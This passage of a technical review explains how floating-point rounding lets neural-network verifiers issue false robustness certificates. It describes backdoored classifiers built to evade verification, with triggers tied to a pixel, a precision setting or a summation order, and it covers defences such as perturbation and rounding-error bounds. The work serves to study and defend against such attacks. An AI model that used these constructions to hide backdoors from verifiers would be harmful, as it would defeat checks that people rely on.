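Small random changes to the parameters should disable the switch, because it depends on two huge numbers cancelling exactly. Before verification, the user replaces every parameter w with a random number between w − ε|w| and w + ε|w|. Zombori and colleagues recommend ε = 10^-9 for their networks. A weight of 2^54 can then change by up to 1.8 × 10^7, so the two large terms will almost certainly differ by far more than the bias of 1.

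In about half of the cases, the difference is negative, so C outputs 0 for every input and the switch stays off. In the other half, the difference is positive and the switch still works, but C now outputs a large number whether or not the 1 survives. The verifier can therefore detect it.

Noise this small has almost no effect on an ordinary network. The original digit classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and MIPVerify still found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images. But the noise must be small enough to preserve the network's behaviour. At ε = 0.01, the accuracy of the backdoored version fell to 37%, even though no test image contained the trigger.

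Zombori and colleagues tested the defence on perturbed networks whose switches still worked. MIPVerify with Gurobi detected the true behaviour of every small network, including the disguised ones. On the digit classifier with the backdoor, it found counterexamples for 75.85% of the images at ε = 10^-3, 91.03% at 10^-6 and 98.3% at 10^-9. A user who had expected about 4% would notice a problem from any of these figures. But the correct figure is 100%, so a certificate for an individual image could be false even after the perturbation.

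A clean result from one perturbed network is also weak evidence about the original, because the noise may have disabled the backdoor. The user can repeat the test with fresh noise. If each perturbation has a 50% chance of disabling the backdoor, the chance that ten independent perturbations all disable it is about one in a thousand. Alternatively, the user can approve and deploy the perturbed network itself. That approval is valid if the noise has disabled the backdoor.

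The defence works against this construction, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. They also considered running the verifier at a higher precision than the network. That might expose this switch, but an attacker could respond with a network whose rounding errors the more precise verifier would miss.

### Merged layers in CROWN

Jia and Rinard showed that loose bounds, which protected the incomplete verifier CROWN from nudging, do not protect it when the attacker designs the network. CROWN's bounds are loose because it has to approximate any ReLU that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If every ReLU stays in one state throughout the region, CROWN has nothing to approximate and its bounds become tight.

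Their network takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers of 16 neurons each. The weights are random, and the biases keep all of these neurons on throughout the region around a chosen image x₀. The next layer has a single neuron, u, whose bias is as high as it can be without turning u on anywhere in the region. In real arithmetic, the input to u reaches a maximum of exactly 0 at one point in the region and is negative elsewhere. The network returns two scores, the output of u and the constant 10^-7. Since u outputs 0 throughout the region in real arithmetic, the second score is always higher, and CROWN certifies the network around x₀.

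Verifiers usually merge layers whose ReLUs are always on, because fewer layers take less time to analyse. Two such layers can be written as one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The two sides are equal in real arithmetic, but the deployed network computes the left side and the verifier computes the right, so they use different operations and make different rounding errors. For intermediate values around 1, a single float32 rounding error can be comparable to the margin. If the errors in the deployed network push u above 10^-7, the label changes.

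Within the region, u is a linear function of the input, so the attacker can calculate the worst point by moving each pixel as far as allowed in the direction that raises u. Jia and Rinard started from that point and searched by adding random noise, as they had against MIPVerify, but with up to 10,000 passes instead of 1,000. They found counterexamples for all five convolution implementations.

The attacker still has to nudge the input in this case, but does not have to search for a near-tie because the network is designed to have one. A margin of 10^-7 might look suspicious, so the attacker can multiply both scores by 10^7 and clip the results to between −2 and 2. The constant score becomes 1, so requiring a minimum margin of 0.001 would no longer block the certificate. The attacker can also spread the factor of 10^7 over several layers that each multiply by 10, much as Zombori and colleagues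 spread ω.

### Large biases that cancel

A verifier that computes exactly would handle the switch in the first construction correctly, but it can still issue false certificates if the network's own rounding errors are large enough. Murray demonstrated this on the exact Lipschitz-based certifier from his other searches by changing only the biases of its three image classifiers.

The original models have no biases. Murray added a large constant B to every neuron in the last hidden layer, then gave the output layer biases that subtract B's contribution from each score. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons the ReLU switches off. The certifier bounds changes in the margin using constants that depend only on the weights, so these constants stay the same.

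The large biases cause a loss of information in float32 because numbers just above 10^6 are 0.0625 apart. A neuron that would output 3.14 without the bias outputs 1,000,003.125 instead of 1,000,003.14. The output layer then multiplies and adds values of this size, which introduces further errors proportional to their size. Subtracting B's contribution returns the scores to their normal scale but does not remove the errors. Murray found that the gap between the float32 and real-arithmetic outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude.

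The models still look normal by the usual measures. The MNIST model's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, compared with 9,574 for the original model. The other two models each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. But Murray's grid search refuted certificates on all three models, although it had refuted none on the originals.

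| Model | Added bias B | Radius | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^6 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 10^6 | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10^6 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

Both images in every refuting pair have 8-bit pixels, so restricting the network to 8-bit images would not prevent the attack.

The counts are lower bounds because the search tries only a small fraction of the images in each region. It follows the gradient of a float64 version of the model, which leads towards smaller margins but not necessarily towards the images with the most damaging float32 errors. The counts also exclude any counterexamples off the 8-bit grid.

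Murray's attack gives the attacker less control than the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues. Their switch lets the attacker choose a trigger and a change of label in advance and apply them to any image. Murray's large biases make the scores noisier everywhere, and the attacker still has to search for images on which the noise changes the label. But Murray's attack needs no special circuit and works against a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. Perturbing the weights would not remove the problem, because the large values in the last hidden layer would still cause errors.

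The certifier cannot distinguish the altered models from the originals, because it uses the same constants for both and their margins are almost the same. Murray also built a certifier that adds a bound on the network's rounding errors to the required margin. It rejected all 598 refuted certificates, but it also certified none of the other images on the altered models at the standard radii.

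## Deployments that compute in another order or precision

The backdoor that Zombori and colleagues built turns on when a particular pixel is bright. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors that turn on when the software or hardware running the network uses a certain number format or adds numbers in a certain order, with no special input needed. Every verifier they tested, including those designed to allow for rounding, issued false certificates for at least one of the networks.

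According to Szász and colleagues, the failure occurs because these verifiers bound the output of the real-arithmetic model. Rounding the bounds outward guarantees that they contain this output, but the deployed model's output can still lie outside them. The researchers call a verifier theoretically sound if it is sound for the real-arithmetic model, and practically sound if it is sound for the deployed one.

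A single deployment can also return different outputs for the same input. Threads on a graphics processor (GPU) may finish in a different order on each run, and their sums then round differently. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the deployed output as the set of all results with non-zero probability. A certificate holds only if every result in the set has the certified property.

### Interval bounds and summation order

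Their proofs use the simplest case, a sum of constants that the number format can represent exactly. Every network contains sums, so a method that fails on such sums fails for networks too.

The first proposition guarantees that if a verifier rounds its intervals outward after every addition, the final interval contains both the exact sum and the floating-point result for the order the verifier followed. At each addition, the lower bounds are no larger than the numbers the deployed model adds, so their sum, rounded down, is no larger than the model's result. The same argument holds in reverse for the upper bounds. If the deployed format and summation order are known, a verifier can therefore be sound for the deployed model by using them. If the order varies, the verifier can take a valid lower bound from the order that gives the smallest result and a valid upper bound from the order that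 gives the largest.

The second proposition is that the intervals can fail without this knowledge. For every rounding mode, there is a sum and an order for which the interval misses the result of another order. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) shows this for 2^53 + 1 + 1 in float64.

| Order | Float64 result | Exact sum | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
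| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 to 2^53 + 2 |

Suppose a verifier bounds the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in float64. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and float64 can represent 2^53 + 2, so no step rounds and the range has zero width. A deployment that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^53, which is 2 below the verifier's lower bound. The verifier's range is correct for the exact sum, but because its own calculation involved no rounding, the range doesn't allow for rounding in a different calculation.

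Sorting the numbers does not reliably produce the smallest result. Starting with the largest number gives the lower total in the sum above, but the higher total for 2^53 and three copies of 1.25. Float64 numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so each 1.25 rounds up to 2 and the total is 2^53 + 6. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and the total rounds to 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general, citing Kao and Wang's proof that a very similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

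More elaborate forms of bound propagation have the same problem. Methods that carry linear expressions reduce to plain intervals when the inputs are constants. Verifiers such as DeepZ also widen the range at each addition, in proportion to the size of the numbers, but the widening can be too small for a longer sum. For example, if the verifier adds nine ones and then 2^53, its lower bound is above 2^53 even after the widening, while a deployment that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones one at a time returns exactly 2^53.

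### Neurons that detect the deployment

Szász and colleagues turned these sums into detector neurons. Every input to a detector is the constant 1, so the detector outputs the sum of its weights and bias. The weights include a number ω that is just large enough that ω + 1 rounds to ω. In float32, ω is 2^24, and in float64 it is 2^53.

| Detector | Terms, in default order | Result from left to right | Exact sum | Backdoor turns on at |
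|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2^24, 1, −2^24 | 0 in float32, 1 in float64 | 1 | 0 in one version, 1 in another |
| Order1 | Four of ω/4, then 1, then four of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 15 | Any value except 0 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

In Order2 and Order3, −ω is the bias, which Szász and colleagues assume the software adds last. Order2 falls to 0 if ω is added in roughly the first half of the sum, because the fractions before it total at most 1 and ω absorbs them and all the later ones. Order3 falls to 0 only if ω comes first or second, which would happen about once in 250 attempts if a program added the weights one at a time in random order.

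They inserted each detector into the same MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used, and switched between two copies of the scores in a similar way. The network keeps its original accuracy of 98.11% while the backdoor is off. Turning the backdoor on shifts each score by one class, which lowers the accuracy to 0.11%. The remaining correct answers come from images that the original network got wrong.

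The precision detectors worked as designed. One network scored 0.11% in float32 and 98.11% in float64, and the other did the reverse. For the order detectors, Szász and colleagues used the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and Flux on one desktop computer with a CPU and a GPU. They fed the network images one at a time or in batches of ten.

| Library and processor | Batch size | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
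|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on the GPU, changing only the batch size took the Order1 network from almost always wrong to almost always right. Order2 turned on in one of the eight environments, and Order3 in none.

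### What the verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues then ran the verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1. The complete verifiers had certified 97 of these for the original network. A verifier that covers the deployments in which the backdoor is on should certify none. All the verifiers ran in float64. β-CROWN also ran once in float32, against the precision network whose backdoor turns on in float64.

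| Verifier | Allowance for rounding | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Rounds intervals outward | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| MN-BaB | Adds a small constant in some cases | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN | None | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| GCP-CROWN | None | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | Widens in proportion to the numbers | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
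| DeepZ and RefineZono | Widens in proportion to the numbers | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Where a verifier missed the backdoor, it certified between 94 and 97 images, about as many as for the original network.

Order1 is easy to detect because its exact sum is 15, which turns the backdoor on in real arithmetic. Any verifier that is sound for real arithmetic therefore cannot certify it. Intervals computed in the default order also include values above 0. For MIPVerify and MN-BaB, the verifier's own order of operations was enough to turn the backdoor on.

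In Order2, the exact sum is 2 and the backdoor is off in real arithmetic. Adding the terms from left to right requires no rounding, so outward rounding does not widen the range, and the verifier's range never includes 0. Szász and colleagues think that four verifiers detected the backdoor because they use wider intervals, or perhaps because they happened to add the terms in a different order. The size of the widening supports the first explanation. In float64, it is 2^-52 times the size of each number, or 2 for a number near 2^53. That is enough to reduce a lower bound of 2 to 0, but it hardly affects the 512 in Order3.

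The same widening failed on the precision detector because it allowed for rounding in float64 rather than float32. At 2^24, a float64 allowance is about 4 × 10^-9, while a float32 allowance would have been 2, enough to cover the missing value. By contrast, the certificates from the float32 run of β-CROWN were false for the real-arithmetic model as well, because the exact sum of that network's detector is 1, which turns its backdoor on.

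No tested deployment activated the Order3 backdoor, so the experiment did not show that any of those certificates was false in practice. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should refuse to issue them anyway, because it is very hard to list every order that a complicated system might use. That is reasonable if nobody knows what software will run the network, but if the user knows that the deployed software always adds ω last, the certificates are correct.

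### How much real deployments vary

The outputs of ordinary networks, which have no detectors, also depend on the machine. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, give an example from a clothing classifier. For one input, two Intel processors returned "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor returned 0.98742346. For an input very close to a decision boundary, the Intel processors still returned "Shirt" and the AMD processor returned "Coat".

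In their main experiments, Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 of them without a GPU, using one version of TensorFlow. One model with one input produced up to 26 different outputs. Each CPU gave the same output every time, but CPUs split up sums differently, depending on how many numbers a processor can handle in one instruction and how many cores share the work. Across nine processor types, two-core machines gave five different outputs and 16-core machines gave three. Some of the differences disappear with more cores because each core's share of the work becomes too small for the widest instructions.

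On GPUs, outputs differed mainly because of the choice of convolution algorithm. Just before the first run, the software times each available algorithm once on random data and picks the fastest for each layer. Other traffic in the computer can affect these timings and change which algorithm is picked. In 33 separate sessions with the same model and input, one Nvidia P100 produced four different outputs. Just restarting a program can therefore change the function that the deployed model computes.

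Even with the algorithm fixed, some GPU routines let threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied the effect on a linear classifier with 1,000 features. They chose inputs exactly on the decision boundary, where the weighted sum should be 0. In 1,000 identical float64 runs, the computed sum varied by up to about 9 × 10^-10 in either direction, so the label could change for the same input. When they deliberately imposed different orders, the variation reached 3 × 10^-9, so repeating a test many times may not reveal the worst case. Once they had moved the inputs about 2.4 × 10^-9 from the boundary, no order changed the label.

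Other programs running on the same GPU can change the order of additions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in the background and tuned their size to push the label towards a chosen class, which worked at least 82.7% of the time for the linear classifier. They also tested a graph neural network, which classifies linked items. On inputs that a standard attack had already perturbed, the background multiplications reduced the average number of correct answers from 326 to 313 out of 500. The largest drop in accuracy they reported was 4.6%. Dividing a GPU between several users also changed the order, while limiting its power had no notable effect.

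Newer work finds similar variation in larger systems. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same language model produces different scores on different serving systems, usually without visibly changing the response. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in language-model software and attributed about 19.4% to numerical precision alone. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) reports that such differences in medical image models are harmless when the margin is large and become visible when they change the leading class.

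Schlögl and colleagues found that this variation rarely changes labels on natural inputs. *TAO* reports that, across four types of GPU, measured errors in individual transformer operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than worst-case bounds.

An attacker can exploit ordinary variation without a detector neuron. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) amplified the small differences between Intel's, Nvidia's and Apple's math libraries. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that hosts some of this work, describes inputs whose label depends only on which library runs the network.

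Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered the network instead, exploiting the fact that GPUs can give different results even for simple calculations. The squares of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, should add up to 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. By making small changes to standard image classifiers, the researchers could usually get two types of GPU to label a chosen image differently, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The attack becomes much less reliable as the number of chosen images grows. Changing the batch size did not reliably stop the attack, and running the network at mixed precision only weakened it. A little further training on clean data removed nearly all of the backdoors.

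### The implementation gap

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a verifier analyses and the program that people run. Most verifiers read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. Developers produce that file by converting their original program, a largely manual step that no tool proves correct. Most publications assume that a guarantee about the file also holds for the original program.

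ONNX leaves the order of operations open and does not define the operations precisely. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence without a formula, and for some other operations it refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. The ONNX community has set up a working group to write a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

A verifier sometimes has to reproduce more than the order of additions. Networks often use functions such as the exponential, for which mainstream compilers only approximate the correctly rounded result. Software that computes softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, often subtracts a constant from every score first to avoid overflow. The subtraction makes no difference in real arithmetic, but it changes the rounding.

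The gap can also produce false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some counterexamples found in real arithmetic, including on benchmarks from the annual verification competition, do not exist in the floating-point version of the same network.

### Who has to know what

For the precision attack, the attacker only has to expect that the user will verify in float64 and deploy in float32, which is a common combination, and that the software will add the terms from left to right. The order attacks require more knowledge, because the attacker needs a deployment whose order turns the backdoor on. The attacker can look for one by running the detector on the same hardware and software, but for Order3 that search would have failed in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

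A user could easily detect the networks in the experiment by running the deployed model on a few labelled images, since it would get almost all of them wrong. The test has to use the real hardware, software and batch size, because the Order1 network looks perfect in some settings. Szász and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get past such a test by making the backdoor depend on a bright pixel as well as on the number format. They also concede that their large weights are "quite obvious to detect", and propose spreading them over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did. They built neither version, so their experiment demonstrates a flaw in the verifiers more than a ready-made attack.

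If the deployment environment were fixed, a verifier could in principle avoid the flaw by using the same format, rounding mode and summation order. For example, if the environment added ω first in the Order3 network, the verifier's range would include 0 and the verifier would not certify the network.

The available settings do not go that far. TensorFlow has an option to use the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different algorithms. Shanmugavelu and colleagues had to rewrite part of a standard library to get a deterministic graph network for comparison. *TAO* argues that forcing identical results on every machine would mean giving up the hardware makers' optimised libraries and redesigning parallel summation. A certificate for one fixed environment would also no longer apply if the operator moved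 to a processor with more cores or changed the batch size.

Changing the precision does not remove the differences between environments. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on a range of CPUs, it gave nine different outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Integer arithmetic is more promising, because integer sums do not depend on order unless they overflow. Schlögl and colleagues cite an earlier report that converting a model to integers removed all deviations. Cordeiro and colleagues caution that integer networks need different verification methods from those mainstream verifiers use. A verifier that must handle floating point on unknown hardware can instead add an error bound that holds for every order of computation, but this widens its ranges.

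## How network verifiers can account for rounding

A verifier can widen its bounds to cover rounding errors, check its solver's answers exactly, or model the deployed arithmetic bit by bit. Users can also choose a network whose arithmetic rounds in a fully specified way or does not round. Some of these remedies address only the verifier's own errors, so the guarantee still applies only to the network computed in real arithmetic. Others also cover the deployed model, but they usually yield fewer certificates or limit the size of the network.

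### Rounding every bound outward

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding protects a verifier from errors in its own computation. To add the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the verifier rounds a + c down and b + d up. With decimal numbers of three significant digits, for example,

[1.23, 1.24] + [45.6, 45.7] = [46.83, 46.94], which becomes [46.8, 47.0].

The result contains the exact sum of any two numbers from the original intervals, but it is almost twice as wide as it needs to be.

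The widening accumulates over a long sum. Suppose the verifier starts at 100 and adds 0.4 ten times. Three-digit numbers above 100 are 1 apart, so at each step the lower end rounds back to 100 and the upper end moves up to the next whole number. After ten steps the interval is [100, 110], although the exact sum is 104. The gaps are much smaller in float32 or float64, but a neuron may add hundreds of products. The next layer then multiplies the widened intervals by its weights and widens them again.

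DeepPoly bounds each neuron by a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer, then substitutes these expressions into one another until only the network's inputs remain. GPUPoly does the same on a graphics processor. Serre, Müller and colleagues claim in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that GPUPoly's certificates allow for rounding both in its own computation and in the network's. GPUPoly uses intervals with outward rounding to account for its own rounding errors. It also widens each product to the next representable number in both directions before adding it, which accounts for rounding in the network.

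GPUPoly's developers say their rule covers every summation order, and Murray assumes that it does. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order varies, and their sum of nine ones and 2^53 is a counterexample to GPUPoly's rule too. Moving every term down to the next representable number lowers the verifier's total by only slightly more than 1, but a deployed network can lose all nine ones to rounding.

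Many leading verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computation. All five took part in the 2026 competition.

### An error bound for every summation order

A verifier can cover an unknown order by bounding the largest possible rounding error in a sum. Take the dot product w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ of n weights and n inputs. The computer rounds each product once, which multiplies it by a factor of 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ u, the unit roundoff. Adding the products takes n − 1 additions in any order, so each product goes through at most n − 1 further roundings. The computed result is therefore a sum of terms wᵢzᵢ(1 + θᵢ), where 1 + θᵢ is the product of at most n such factors. This gives

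|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The bound assumes that nothing overflows, and it needs a tiny extra term for products below the format's normal range. When nu is small, γₙ is close to nu. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, γₙ is about 4.7 × 10^-5 in float32 and 8.7 × 10^-14 in float64.

The bound is much larger when the order of the additions is unknown. A program that adds 784 products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, puts each product through only ten additions. A verifier designed for this order could replace γ₇₈₄ with γ₁₁, which is about 70 times smaller.

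A verifier that uses this bound catches the Order3 detector, which was missed by every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested. In float32 this neuron adds 512 ones and 2^24, then a bias of −2^24, and the exact result is 512. The absolute values of the 513 products sum to 2^24 + 512, and multiplying this by γ₅₁₃ gives an error bound of about 513. The verifier's range for the neuron therefore includes 0, the value that turns the backdoor on, so it cannot certify the network. It also cannot certify the network when the deployed software always adds 2^24 last, even though a certificate would then be correct.

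The bound does not cover some deployments. Murray's formula for a layer adds the bias after the dot product, as Order3 does, so it does not cover software that starts the sum with the bias. Counting the bias as one more product would fix this, but would require a larger allowance for big biases. The bound still holds for fused multiply-add instructions, which multiply and add with a single rounding. Winograd convolution would need its own bound because it multiplies sums of inputs rather than the inputs themselves. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

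The bound therefore resolves the objection from Szász and colleagues for ordinary dot products in a known floating-point format, but it does not cover every way a library might compute a layer.

### Murray's certifier

Murray uses this bound to extend the Lipschitz-based check, which accepts an input x at radius ε if the margin exceeds L·ε. A deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount even when two inputs are arbitrarily close. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the margin.

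Let m be the margin in real arithmetic and m̂ the one that the deployed network computes. For every input x′ in the ball of radius ε around x,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball,
m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε,
m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre.

E_ball bounds the rounding error in the margin anywhere in the ball, and E_centre bounds it at x. Together the three lines show that m̂(x′) is positive whenever

m̂(x) > L·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

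The certifier needs both error terms because the proof uses real arithmetic to relate the margins at x and x′, but the network computes both margins in floating point.

To find the error terms, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If D is the largest possible deviation of a layer's input from its real-arithmetic value, the deviation of its output is at most

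α·D + β.

The factor α accounts for how much the layer can stretch the errors it receives, and is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. The term β covers the layer's new rounding errors. It is roughly the product of γₙ, the spectral norm of W with its entries replaced by their absolute values, and the largest possible length of the input vector. For example, with 784 inputs, a value of 3 for this second norm and an input of length 10, each float32 layer adds an error of up to about 0.0014, and ReLUs add none. The deviation starts at zero because the network's input is already a machine number.

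All of this assumes that no value overflows. Before using a layer's error bound, the certifier checks that neither a product nor the sum of the absolute products can exceed the largest number in the format anywhere in the ball. This check uses the deviation calculated for the previous layer, so the certifier alternates between checking for overflow and calculating the deviation.

The certificate also depends on the spectral norms, and underestimating them would make the certificate unsound. A simple upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On Murray's models, bounds of this kind overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over the whole network, the overestimate is a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, so the certifier would accept nothing.

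Gram iteration bounds the spectral norm more tightly than the Frobenius norm does. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After k steps, the certifier computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes k square roots, which undo the squaring and shrink the overestimate. For the 128 × 128 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is about 11.3, but the bound after 12 steps is about 1.0006.

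The verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues runs this iteration in exact rational arithmetic, which takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 model. Murray instead multiplies the matrices in float64, uses the dot-product formula to bound the error of each multiplication, and adds that bound to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 model. On the three image models that both certifiers handled, the norms differ from the exact ones by at most 3.5 parts in 10^11.

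### What the certificates cost

Murray tested the certifier on six networks running in float32: the three image classifiers from his attacks, one network that classifies particle collisions (HIGGS), and two that recognise handwritten characters (EMNIST). The table gives the share of test inputs that each check certified.

| Model | Real-arithmetic check | Floating-point check | With measurements |
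|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 model lost 27 percentage points, while the 62-class EMNIST model, which has the same hidden layers, lost just over one. Murray traces the difference to the length of the input vector relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the vector, while the real-arithmetic requirement L·ε grows with the radius. The vector is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long on EMNIST. On average, the allowance for rounding was slightly larger than L·ε on CIFAR-10 and 8% of L·ε on EMNIST.

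The last column shows how many certificates Murray recovered by measuring the network before deployment. He ran a float64 copy on each test input and compared its last hidden layer with that of the float32 network. The difference, plus the small error bound for float64, replaces the worst-case deviation at x. He also used the float64 run to measure the size of the values in each layer, which is often far below the worst case, and this reduces the allowance for the rest of the ball. The certificate still covers other summation orders because the allowance for x′ assumes the worst one.

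The check took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or 5 to 16 with the measurements. The norms had to be calculated once beforehand, which took 5.5 to 192 seconds. The check rejected the 598 refuted certificates on the altered models and every false certificate from Murray's continuous search. In float64, the certifier lost no certificates by allowing for rounding. In float16, it accepted nothing. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, γₙ is about 3.5 in float16, so the possible error is larger than the sum of the absolute products.

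Murray also ran GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolkit, on the five image models. As shipped, its float32 mode also does the analysis in float32, and the outward rounding quickly makes its bounds useless. So he built a more generous version that does the analysis in float64 and widens only the products to allow for float32 rounding. The table gives the share of test images that each tool both certified and classified correctly.

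| Model | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous float32 | GPUPoly, float32 as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
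| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

GPUPoly also took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, even in the generous version. Murray attributes the lost certificates to GPUPoly's use of an allowance for rounding on every product, because these allowances multiply through the depth and width of the network. His own certifier adds a single allowance to the margin at the end.

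The choice of networks helps Murray's certifier, since all of them were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification. An ordinary network usually has a much larger global Lipschitz constant, so the certifier might accept few of its inputs even in real arithmetic. In other respects the comparison favours GPUPoly, which had to certify only a box inside Murray's ball. The generous version also does not fully allow for rounding in float32 additions, so it is not sound for float32.

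### What the proofs cover

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. The Rocq proofs take standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms, and the dot-product proof covers only left-to-right summation. The textbook argument above extends the result to other orders, but that argument has not been checked in Rocq.

The results came from a separate program, about 2,000 lines of Python with no formal proof. Murray tested its real-arithmetic part against the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, and it gave identical outputs on their three models. For the floating-point parts he relied on careful auditing. He reports using generative AI to develop both the Rocq proofs and the Python code. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so readers mainly have to trust the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The Python code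 has no comparable safeguard. Generating the program directly from the proofs would close this gap, but Murray leaves that to future work.

The theory also assumes that the deployed software follows the IEEE standard for very small numbers. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them with zero in float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn this off, so he ran the networks with his own code. He derives slightly larger error terms that would cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but has not checked the derivation in Rocq.

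### Checking a solver's answer

A MILP verifier could avoid its solver's rounding errors by running the whole search in exact rational arithmetic. Running the search in floating point and then checking the solver's conclusion in exact arithmetic takes less computation.

To certify robustness, the verifier needs a proven lower bound on the smallest margin. Suppose the margin is c·x, with constraints Ax ≥ b and known limits on each variable. For any vector y with no negative entries, every x that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

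c·x ≥ y·b + (c − Aᵀy)·x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is easy to find by setting each variable to whichever of its limits gives the lower result. The solver supplies a good y. If rounding makes y slightly wrong, the bound is a little weaker but still valid, provided the final calculation is exact or rounds down.

For example, the smallest x between 0 and 1 with 3x ≥ 1 is one third. If the solver returns y = 0.333, the right-hand side is 0.333 + 0.001x, which is at least 0.333. If it returns 0.334, the right-hand side is 0.334 − 0.002x, which is at least 0.332. Both 0.333 and 0.332 are correct lower bounds on one third.

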